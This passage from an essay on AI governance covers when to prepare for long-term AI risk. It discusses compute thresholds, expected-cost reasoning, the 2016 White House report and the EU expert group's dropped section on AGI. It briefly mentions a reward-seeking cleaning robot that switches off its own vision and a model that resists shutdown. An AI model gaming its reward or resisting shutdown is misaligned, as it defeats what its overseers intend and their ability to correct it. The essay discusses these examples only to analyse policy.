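Late control can sometimes work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that rich democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then largely cleaned them up. This worked because the pollutants were familiar and the environment could tolerate the delay. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. The article puts AI in its most difficult group, with cloning and nanotechnology, because each name covers many different activities. The most advanced AI does resemble nuclear power in one helpful respect, since only a handful of companies can afford to build it. But if the harm were sudden or irreversible, there would be no chance to catch up later, and the two sides disagree about whether it would be.

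### How an early framing lasts

Laws and habits of thought, like machines, can become entrenched. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), which Price quotes, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warn that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. This has happened in AI policy in at least four ways.

Legislators copy definitions from one another. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it had already shown that governments could administer such a rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules up to June 2026, found that the order's threshold was still the reference point for most US state bills on the most capable models. California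 and New York regulate developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that California's version will also become a template, because companies are unlikely to run different safety practices in different states. The EU expert group's guidelines also contributed to a later law, the AI Act.

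Experts who describe a problem first tend to be asked to advise again. Yoshua Bengio supported the California bill that Newsom vetoed, then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and vice-chair of another of the code's working groups. The companies giving advice were also largely the same everywhere, and CSIS notes that poorer countries were not represented.

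Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute under governments that talked a great deal about safety. Both countries have since dropped "safety" from the institute's name, but the institutes still test models before release. In 2026 the American institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it examines. A body with staff, contracts and expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities will probably keep doing that work even when political priorities shift.

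**Standards and investments.** According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), technologies often become locked in more because people have coordinated around them and sunk money into them than because they are better. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible, such as long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Large data centres have all of these. Computing could also repeat the "hedging circle" that Collingridge described in electricity planning. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra power stations just in case. Demand then grows as customers get used to the plentiful supply, which seems to confirm the forecast.

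Many early ideas have disappeared, however. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. New York and California removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before they became law, although Illinois kept it. The ideas that survived were mostly easy to copy or close to what companies were already doing. The computing threshold has lasted, but that does not prove it constrained anyone, since legislators may have reused it because they had nothing better.

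### Acting now or waiting

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the probability of a danger and the difficulty of late control combine. Preparing now costs 1. If the danger arrives and nobody has prepared, late action costs 5 and has a 20% chance of failing, which adds a loss of 100. The expected cost of being caught unprepared is therefore 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 25.

If *p* is the probability that the danger arrives, the average loss from waiting is 25*p*. If early preparation always works, the loss is 1 whether or not the danger arrives, so preparing is worthwhile when 25*p* is greater than 1, or *p* exceeds 4%. If preparation works only half the time and otherwise makes no difference to the harm, it prevents an average loss of 12.5*p* and is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 8%.

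The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Preparing pays when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Early preparation always works | 4% |
| It works half the time | 8% |
| It works one time in ten | 40% |
| It works half the time, and public alarm costs a further 1 | 16% |
| It always works, but clear warning signs cut the failure rate of late action to 5% | 10% |
| It always works, and the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 100 | 0.05% |

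The last row applies Price's rule, and a loss a hundred times larger lowers the threshold to one in 2,000. It also shows why Pascal's mugging is a problem, because a large enough loss would push the threshold below any given probability. The figure of 25 is Collingridge's contribution. If late action cost no more than early action and were as reliable, there would be no reason to act early. Richards and colleagues expect plenty of warning before any catastrophe, which would make late action more likely to succeed and raise the threshold.

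The claim that would most help the sceptics' case is that early work is ineffective. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safeguards for AGI with trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If he is right, preparation almost never works, and with these numbers, a success rate below 4% would not make it worthwhile even if the danger were certain to arrive. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that researchers have already published a good deal of safety work, some of it by Yampolskiy himself, and that safety methods may take longer to develop than the machines. Publications show that people can do the work early, but not that it will protect anyone. Their better reply is that AI already exists, so methods tested on today's systems may carry over to later ones. How much carries over is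 a factual question, and the answer could be very different for securing a laboratory's computers than for, say, giving a future machine the right goals.

Another sceptical reply is that nobody can know the probability. Richards and colleagues write in Noema that the unknowns multiply so fast as forecasts reach further ahead that planning around them becomes impractical. But not knowing the probability is not in itself a reason to wait, because someone who waits is acting as if it were below the threshold. Suppose we know only that the probability is between 1% and 20%, and that preparation always works. Preparing would cost 0.75 more than waiting at 1%, and waiting would cost 4 more than preparing at 20%. Someone who wants to minimise their greatest possible regret would therefore prepare. If preparation works half the time and alarm costs a further 1, the same rule favours waiting, because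 preparing could cost about 1.9 more than waiting, while waiting could cost at most 0.5 more than preparing.

Unlike the other drawbacks of early attention, public alarm can do harm whether or not the danger ever arrives. In September 2026, Axios reported an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. The story spread with a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Such a panic counts against early attention only if it does damage, for instance by leading people to refuse useful tools or legislators to pass a bad law. It also comes more from publicity than from preparation, since a government can fund safety tests without announcing a probability of doom. Campaigners might reply that governments rarely fund anything the public isn't worried about.

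### A wrong picture can last too

The mechanisms that preserve a good early framing will also preserve a bad one. In the 1930s a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling cite the case as an example of a few experts dominating a field. Early attention to lead failed to protect people because it gave that limit official standing.

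The computing threshold may be going the same way. It assumes that the most dangerous models are those that took the most computing to train. Since 2023, developers have learned to build more capable models with less training computing, by training small models on the output of large ones and by letting models compute for longer when they answer. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, although its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos may well exceed the threshold, since these counts depend on what companies disclose, but a regulator relying on the list would still have missed it.

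Similar warnings come from other fields. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace went too far. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how researchers easily got around clumsy legislative bans on cloning.

The calculation can include the possibility that early work entrenches a wrong picture of the danger. Suppose this happens half the time, raising the expected cost of late action from 25 to 40, and early work addresses the right danger the other half. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the danger is more than 20% likely. If the wrong picture instead doubles the later cost to 50, preparing isn't worthwhile however likely the danger is.

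This is a serious objection to early attention, but it doesn't justify silence, because framings form whether or not anyone warns about long-term risk. Since 2023, international AI summits have moved from safety to investment and adoption, and that emphasis may be just as hard to change. A focus on present harm can also be too narrow. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes "governance lock-in" around AI's direct environmental effects, which leaves out how AI can prolong the life of polluting industries.

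The objection favours early work that people can revise and that remains useful if the first guess was wrong. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for harm that AI causes, protection for whistleblowers, and thresholds that officials can replace entirely, including the metric. An incident register would record both a biased hiring program and a model that resists shutdown. However, LawAI's *comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* warned that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless someone champions them. CSIS did find that most of the rules it compared allowed for updates, and the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as risky without a new law. California's legislators considered and then dropped a weaker mechanism, under which the attorney general would have had to ask them for a new law first.

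## How early guidance from governments and professional bodies handled the question

Between 2016 and 2021, before most countries had any law on AI, governments and professional bodies published a great deal of non-binding guidance on AI ethics. These texts are good evidence of how their writers chose to treat long-term risk, but not of whether they chose well, unless they gave reasons. The White House under President Obama gave the fullest reasons.

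### The White House report

In 2016 White House officials held five public workshops on AI and collected 161 written comments. The result, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), came out in October. The council coordinates science policy across the federal government, and it argued as follows:

- AGI is at least decades away. The council saw "a broad chasm" between AGI and the software of 2016, which could do only particular tasks.
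- Long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".
- For the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
- The best way to prepare for speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist, while paying for research on more advanced AI and on how to manage it.

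The council had thinner support than it suggested for its forecast that AGI was at least decades away. It had good grounds for distrusting optimists. Herbert Simon, one of AI's pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. But that history counts against confident forecasts of any kind. The council's own notes cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. They also reported that expert opinion on the arrival of AGI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and that half the AI researchers in one survey thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2040. This evidence better supports the conclusion that nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Less than ten years after the forecast, NVIDIA's chief executive said that it had arrived.

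Obama told *Wired* that leaving a distant danger alone is reasonable if somebody will notice when it comes closer. He wanted benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, so that a later generation could "see it coming and figure it out". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligent machines under control, quotes the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

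The council asked researchers what the benchmarks might be. Their suggestions included a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person, and a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The council recommended that officials watch for such milestones and that companies tell the government when one was near, but its 2016 plan did not say what officials should do in response. By 2023, chatbots could translate all those languages and write the poems.

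### Are the policies the same?

If the council was right about the policies, a minister can adopt them without settling the argument over superintelligence. A measure justified by its present benefits is worth taking at any probability of catastrophe, including zero. But the council qualified its claim with "almost" and did not list the exceptions, some of which are easy to find.

| Measure | If the fears are justified | If they are not |
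|---|---|---|
| Hiring AI experts into government | Officials can recognise the danger | Officials can regulate cars and medical devices better |
| Research on keeping AI systems under control | May prevent a catastrophe | Makes ordinary products more reliable |
| Company reports on new capabilities | Give warning | Cost little and help with planning |
| More money for AI research in general | May bring the danger closer | Brings useful products sooner |
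| Limits on training the most powerful models | Buy time | Delay useful products for nothing |
| Restrictions on releasing such models openly | Keep dangerous abilities from spreading | Hold back small companies and outside researchers |

The council's best example is research on control. Its report quotes at length from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which may switch off its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess. A company that sells robot vacuum cleaners has to solve this problem, and so does anyone building a far more capable machine.

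In recommending more money for AI research, the council took a side in the debate over long-term risk, perhaps the right one, although it described its policies as suitable for both sides. Federal agencies were then spending about $1.2 billion a year on unclassified AI research, and the council wanted a steady increase. None of its 23 recommendations reserved a share for safety. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, had said at one of the workshops that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Someone who thought the fears about long-term risk were justified might well have wanted the safety research done first.

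The recommendations contain no limit on training, which was easy to defend in 2016. The best-known systems of the time played Go and labelled photographs, so a limit would have held up useful work without stopping anything dangerous. The policies looked the same "whether or not the fears are justified" because the council had already assumed that AGI was far off. If AGI were two years away, a government that believed the fears would want to slow developers down, while one that didn't would want to leave them alone. The quoted phrase therefore covers only whether a distant danger is real.

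Speakers at the early workshops liked the advice to build capacity on present problems. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, quotes Kay Firth-Butterfield, who sat on an AI company's ethics panel and thought that making today's algorithms explain their decisions would also make later systems clearer. Some methods carry over less well to later systems. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the workshop on safety that the most effective protection was to list the possible bad outcomes and write tests to rule out each one. Such tests might have caught the photo program that labelled dark-skinned faces as gorillas, but they only catch failures that somebody has thought of. MIRI's Andrew Critch argued in his comment to the White House that nobody should build a superintelligent machine by trial and error. He wanted a theory that could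 predict the machine's behaviour before anyone ran it, even in testing. A testing department that had dealt only with biased photo software would help somewhat with such a machine, but it would lack that theory, which is the hardest part.

### Those who replied

Some commenters wanted the government to calm the public. In *Public Interest Comment*, written for the libertarian Niskanen Center, Hagemann (2016) asked officials to avoid doomsday scenarios and treat them with "dismissive skepticism", arguing that exaggerated worries could hold the technology back. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers, told the White House that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery blamed public fear on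 the media and celebrities with no expertise. It added that exaggerated belief in AI also does harm, because people then use it where it doesn't work.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was more concerned about control than its view of superintelligence would suggest. It made two recommendations that anyone afraid of losing control of advanced AI could have supported. It called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and it asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions wherever people cannot keep up, citing high-speed share trading as an example of the danger.

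Officials adopted the calm tone but did not follow Hagemann in staying silent about long-term risks. They described a future in which people lose control of their destiny or die out, said science fiction had long dealt with the subject, and still recommended research.

MIRI called the result "very promising" and found the recommendations on AGI reasonable. Its director, Nate Soares, had advised the White House against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about AI's future and the technology could save lives soon. He asked for technical research on safety and for incentives that would lead developers to cooperate instead of racing. MIRI was one of the most worried organisations in the world and the government was hardly worried at all, so the two levels of concern probably led to similar policies, at least in 2016. MIRI did have an interest in the funding, since it carried out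 the kind of research it wanted funded. The agreement ended by September 2025, when Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to work on superintelligence, a policy that only people who thought the fears were justified would adopt.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected straight away. The council had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, compared it instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and had played the subject down "to avoid alarming the public". He offers no evidence for this, and the council's notes show real doubt about AGI, so sincere scepticism explains the wording at least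 as well. But his suspicion points to a risk that people who worry about public alarm tend to overlook. If readers believe that officials choose their words to keep everybody calm, they will no longer be reassured by what officials say.

Hibbard's proposals also include an exception to the claim about policies. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He accepted that this would also help criminals, so he proposed a government programme to detect and analyse powerful AI, similar to those that look for nuclear and biological weapons. Almost nobody would fund such a programme just to address biased hiring software.

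### Stanford's hundred-year study

The month before the White House report, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of seventeen experts chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone. AI100 is based at Stanford University and appoints a new panel every five years. Oren Etzioni, who argued with Bostrom in public that year, sat on the first panel. He had also opened the White House workshops, where, according to Conn, he said there was ample time to deal with AGI later.

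The panel found no reason to think AI an imminent threat to humankind, and thought superhuman robots were probably impossible. It also made an unusual argument about public alarm, which implies that fear makes AI more dangerous. If society approaches AI mainly with fear, it wrote, the resulting missteps will slow the technology or "drive it underground", which will get in the way of work on making it safe. This could happen, since researchers who expect a hostile reception may stop publishing their failures. But the panel wrote that the missteps "will result" without giving a case in which they had.

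It also called inappropriate regulation, meaning rules written by people who don't understand AI, "a tragic mistake". It noted that an official without expertise may refuse a promising application, or just as easily approve a bad one on the word of the company selling it. It praised privacy laws that combine broad duties with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement.

The panel was willing to start early discussions about long-term futures it judged likely, though it considered another kind of future close to fantasy. It wrote that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth AI would create, although it expected most of that wealth in the longer term. It also thought that near-term decisions about design and policy would have lasting effects, which is the defenders' argument about entrenchment.

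The Stanford committee in charge of the report had asked its panel about life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and had excluded military uses. A panel with those instructions could hardly have said much about superintelligence in 2050, so readers overstate the report's reassurance when they treat it as a finding about AI in general.

The AI100 study has kept the same twelve questions so that its panels can compare their answers, and on this subject the answer changed within ten years. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils* reports that the second panel, in 2021, wanted more attention to everyday uses of AI and to the ways people abuse them. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the third panel's main findings, published in November 2026. They include that risks "once seen as pure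 science fiction" are now emerging while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention, and that military AI has gone from speculation to a transformative force in active wars.

### A chapter of its own, or a duty that covers everything

The White House and the first Stanford panel both gave reasons for setting long-term risk aside. In January 2017, researchers, executives and philosophers at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, instead gave it a separate section in the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. At least 90% of the participants supported each principle. The first 18 concern research and ethics, including privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, and the last five come under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

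Two of those five contradict the White House fairly directly. One is that, because there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The other is that planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact, which comes close to Price's rule. A third is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be under strict controls. California's legislature endorsed the whole list in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

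The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, also gave the safety of AGI and superintelligence a separate chapter in the first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2016. *Ethically Aligned Design* warned that safety might be hard to add to highly capable systems afterwards, much as Collingridge would have predicted. The chapter remained in the second draft a year later but was gone from the finished edition of 2019. The chapter on autonomous weapons was gone too, so the editors had not necessarily changed their minds about AGI in particular. The removal still shows the weakness of a separate chapter, which editors can cut without changing the rest of the book.

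Britain's House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The report dealt mainly with AI built for particular tasks, and treated the fear of hostile machines largely as a question of public opinion. Many AI researchers had told the committee that the public was too pessimistic about AI, and blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting. The committee agreed that coverage was sometimes sensationalist, but advised the government against interfering with the press or promoting an entirely positive picture. It wanted ministers to build trust and explain the risks, which is a sensible model for people who believe that alarm does harm. One of the committee's five proposed principles was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings. Policymakers can apply this principle to both military drones and superintelligence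 without forecasting how AI will develop.

Intergovernmental bodies preferred general duties of this sort. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 that do not mention AGI. Under these principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer recommendation in November 2021. It calls for humans to make the final decision wherever the effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse. It also notes that in the long term AI could challenge people's sense of their own agency, but contains little else about long-term risks.

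Governments that disagree about superintelligence can all accept a general duty, and they can extend it without adding a chapter on AGI. In 2023 the OECD countries removed the requirement for human-defined objectives from their definition of AI. A year later they added that someone must be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. But a ministry can meet a requirement to avoid "unreasonable" risk for years without asking what a much more capable system might do, and the duty gives it no reason to hire anyone who would ask.

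### What the counts show

The best-known comparison of such texts is *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. They collected 84 documents and sorted their contents under eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Long-term risk was not one of the eleven. Warnings about superintelligence and about hackers would both have counted as avoidance of harm, so we can't tell from the figure of 60 how many of the writers had considered future AI systems.

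In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), Thilo Hagendorff also looked for gaps. He compared 22 major guidelines and found accountability, privacy or fairness in about 80% of them. He listed hostile AGI and existential threats among the subjects that guidelines raised very occasionally or not at all. At least one guideline did raise such threats, since his sample included the Asilomar principles. Guidelines therefore usually left the matter out, even in the years just after Musk's and Hawking's warnings, and rarely gave it a separate chapter.

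Hagendorff found that the guidelines also gave little space to badly paid data labellers, AI's energy use and its political abuse. This is a problem for the distraction argument, because long-term risk can't have crowded these subjects out of documents in which it barely appeared. He suggests instead that writers favoured problems with a technical remedy. Engineers can measure fairness and privacy in code, but not the working conditions of a subcontractor's staff.

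Both studies cover only the period before ChatGPT's release, and both give a company's one-page list the same weight as a recommendation that dozens of governments negotiated. Counting principles also doesn't measure their influence. Hagendorff cites an experiment in which Andrew McNamara and colleagues asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make a series of ethical decisions. Those who had first seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics decided no differently from those who had not. Ministers may be more attentive to guidance than programmers are, but that isn't a safe assumption.

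A count is least able to explain omissions. A committee may leave out superintelligence because its members think the idea is absurd, their instructions stop at 2030, they could not agree, or they were afraid of frightening people. The finished text looks the same in each case. Earlier drafts can help distinguish these reasons, and the EU's expert group published one.

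## The EU expert group's guidelines and the law that followed

In June 2018 the European Commission gathered 52 experts from companies, universities, consumer groups and trade unions to advise it on AI. The group had to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy recommendations for governments. A draft of the guidelines came out on 18 December 2018. The final version, published on 8 April 2019, contained much less about advanced AI. Several participants have explained the change, and the EU's AI Act, which grew out of the group's work, gives some idea of how much the change mattered.

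### The section on longer-term concerns

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) contains a list of five "critical concerns". The first four involved technology that existed or was close: identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, governments that score the moral character of their citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, dealt with "potential longer-term concerns" and had three examples:

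- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI that has experiences. The group noted that no theory of consciousness is widely accepted, but that conscious machines might suffer a great deal and might need rights. Laboratories in France, Japan and the United States were already trying to build one.
- Artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them. The group feared that people could then no longer keep responsibility in human hands.
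- AGI that improves itself without supervision, each generation building a more powerful one. Even if the first designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that those values survived the redesigns.

The group argued for including them in only a few lines. It called such concerns speculative "by their very nature" and thought their probability might be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high. It concluded that Europe should keep them in view and spend money on reducing the uncertainty. The group was applying the low bar for investigation that Price published more than four years later, and it asked for even less than he did. Section 5.5 did not propose any bans, rules or duties for companies.

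The group called the probability of these risks "very low", but it also compared them to "black swans", which it defined as events so rare that science cannot compute their probability. These claims conflict, because if nobody can compute the probability, nobody can say that it is very low. The case for research still holds, and may even be stronger, since not knowing the probability is a reason to study the risks. But the words "very low" made the section easier to dismiss.

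The choice of examples caused more trouble. Two of the three are about machines that have moral standing or moral opinions, and only the third is about losing control of a powerful system. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, had argued along the same lines in *Should we fear* (2018), which described problems that were probably distant and very uncertain but could do enormous damage. His main example was artificial consciousness, and he wanted a moratorium on creating it. A member who worried about uncontrollable AI but thought conscious machines absurd had to accept or reject both concerns together.

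In a notice above section 5.5, the group said that the section had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed how far these areas raised concerns. A milder version appeared above the whole list of five. So the experts had not agreed on facial recognition or citizen scoring either, and they asked the public for help with both.

### What the commenters wanted

More than 500 people and organisations replied during the six-week consultation. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, describes the replies in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Respondents largely agreed on some subjects, such as the need for more advice on what to do when two principles conflict. But they contradicted each other outright on AGI and artificial moral agents, as the group's members did. They also disagreed about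 the tone of the draft, which some found too negative about AI and others too optimistic.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, made the public-alarm argument in full and asked the experts to delete section 5.5. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* called the concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, as to build the space station from Lego by accident. If the section stayed, the think tank wanted another on the long-term benefits of advances that nobody can yet foresee. That request was reasonable, since there is no good reason to include speculation about harms but exclude speculation about benefits.

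But the think tank objected to much more than the draft's treatment of the long term. It thought the whole draft was so gloomy that it would discourage students from careers in AI and make the public slower to accept useful products. It also asked the group to drop the requirements for transparency and explainability, leave out autonomous weapons, and remove the right to know when one is dealing with a machine, which it expected to seem outdated in a decade or two. The group refused nearly all of this. The final guidelines include explicability among their four principles and transparency among their seven requirements, and they still include concerns about covert AI and weapons. The group did cut section 5.5, but probably not because of the think tank, since it rejected almost all of the think tank's other requests.

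The section's natural defenders did not defend it. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield replied for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and never mentioned section 5.5 or AGI. They wanted robustness and safety to remain separate requirements, because nobody would trust a bridge that was strong but dangerous to its users, or safe until somebody attacked it. Avin and Belfield, in *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, drew most of their suggestions from a study of how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI over the next five years. They included:

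- mathematical proof that a program will behave as intended
- "red teams" that attack a system in order to find its weaknesses
- confidential reporting of flaws, and protection for whistleblowers
- a risk assessment before researchers publish especially sensitive results
- in some circumstances, monitoring of the hardware, data and skilled people that AI development depends on.

They also advised against telling either the "robot apocalypse" or the "automation boon" story about AI. Avin and Belfield don't explain why they passed over section 5.5. They may have thought arguing for it was hopeless, or may have cared more about the measures than the label. Every item on their list makes sense for the AI of 2019, and most would also be useful against a much more dangerous system. The expert group merged robustness and safety into a single requirement anyway.

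### Why the examples ended up in a footnote

The final guidelines kept a short paragraph under the old heading of the section on long-term risks, which says that high-impact and uncertain concerns call for regular assessment. A footnote says that some people count AGI, artificial consciousness and moral agents among such concerns, while many others think them unrealistic. The final guidelines dropped the proposal to spend money on reducing the uncertainty, and they didn't assign the assessments to anyone in particular. Alexander Fanta and Chris Klöver interviewed Metzinger and other members of the group after the final guidelines appeared. *No red lines*, the resulting article, which AlgorithmWatch published in English, slightly overstates the change when it says that the section "disappeared completely" apart from a hint in a footnote.

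Klöver and Fanta give two accounts of how the text changed, which are easy to confuse. The first concerns "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were asked to draw them up. Their list included citizen scoring, identifying people by facial recognition, AI that operates in disguise and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger says the industry members then pressed for the term to be removed, and it was. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC says the same and names the head of Digitaleurope, the technology industry's main lobby in Brussels, who declined to comment. Half of the group's 52 members represented industry, counting trade associations, and only four were experts in ethics.

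The other story, about section 5.5, names two academics as opponents. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi reportedly threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. Klöver and Fanta mention that Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, but they offer no evidence that this affected his view. The evidence of industry influence is therefore much stronger for the red lines than for the long-term section. Even on the red lines, Metzinger overstates the loss when he says that nothing non-negotiable remained. As Smuha points out, the final text says that certain rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should proceed with a system whose conflicts have no ethically acceptable solution.

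Metzinger gave a fuller version three years later in an interview, Sentience Institute's *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022). He recalled several AI professors saying they would not sign the document if it even mentioned superintelligence or AGI. Others, including professional ethicists, told him that mass unemployment and autonomous weapons were the real problems. He said the industry lobbyists were afraid that the public would come to fear AI and that they would then be unable to sell their services. If his memory is right, members made both main arguments against early attention in the same meetings, with the lobbyists worried about public alarm and the scholars about distraction from other problems.

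Smuha's account differs in emphasis. She writes that AGI and moral agents caused more discussion than any other subject, and that members argued about them until the last hour of their last meeting. The division on this question "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Nearly everybody accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and moral agents were such risks at all. The final paragraph and footnote closely match her description.

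Both witnesses have a stake in the dispute, since Smuha had run the process and was defending it against the charge that companies had captured it, while Metzinger had lost the argument. But their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Lobbyists and professors can oppose the same paragraph for different reasons, and then the division will not follow stakeholder groups. In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) himself blames "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" together.

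The threat not to sign is the least convincing part of Metzinger's account. The final footnote does mention AGI and superintelligence, yet all 52 members signed, and none used their right to attach a dissenting opinion. Either the threats were a bargaining tactic, or the footnote was enough to satisfy the members who made them. Such threats carried weight because the group was supposed to adopt its text by consensus if possible, so a few determined members could delay a document the Commission wanted by spring. This gave small groups enough leverage to get a section cut or a footnote kept.

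Klöver and Fanta don't quote Dignum or Floridi, and Dignum's reasons remain unclear. Floridi's general view is well known. He had already urged people to stop worrying about science-fiction scenarios in a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and he developed the point in Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. Neither piece discusses the guidelines, but the later one answers the reasoning of section 5.5 almost step by step:

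- A superintelligent machine "could" exist only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. A teapot could be orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars in the same sense, as Bertrand Russell once observed, and nobody need act on it.
- Being "better safe than sorry" about bare possibilities would oblige people to carry a wooden stake in case they met a vampire.
- Progress so far is no evidence. Climbing a tree brings a person closer to the moon but is not the first stage of a journey there.
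- The worry belongs to rich societies and is "irresponsibly distracting" when 2.2 billion people have no safely managed drinking water.

The first two are good objections to an argument based only on what is possible. Section 5.5 came close to making such an argument, since it gave no evidence that any of its three examples was becoming more likely. But neither objection works against a risk supported by some evidence, so the case against considering such a risk depends on the third. Floridi wrote that the smart technologies of the day had the intelligence of an abacus, "i.e., zero", and that adding zeros makes no progress. He published this in the year ChatGPT came out, and few people would now defend it in those terms. His last point would count equally against most of the guidelines, since they don't help provide drinking water either.

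In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" but were still the best in the world on their subject. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him with passages that the group did not use, agreed with both judgements in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019).

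The argument about AGI also took time that the group badly needed. The group had nine months to write the guidelines and had hoped to test its checklist for developers on real cases before publishing, but could not. Talks on the second document, on laws, stopped in November 2018 because members feared the guidelines would be late. Smuha blames the Commission's deadline for the untested checklist, not the argument about AGI, and the group had many other things to argue about. Still, the distraction argument holds here to the extent that debating superintelligence left less time to discuss nearer concerns such as hiring software.

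### From seven requirements to a law organised by use

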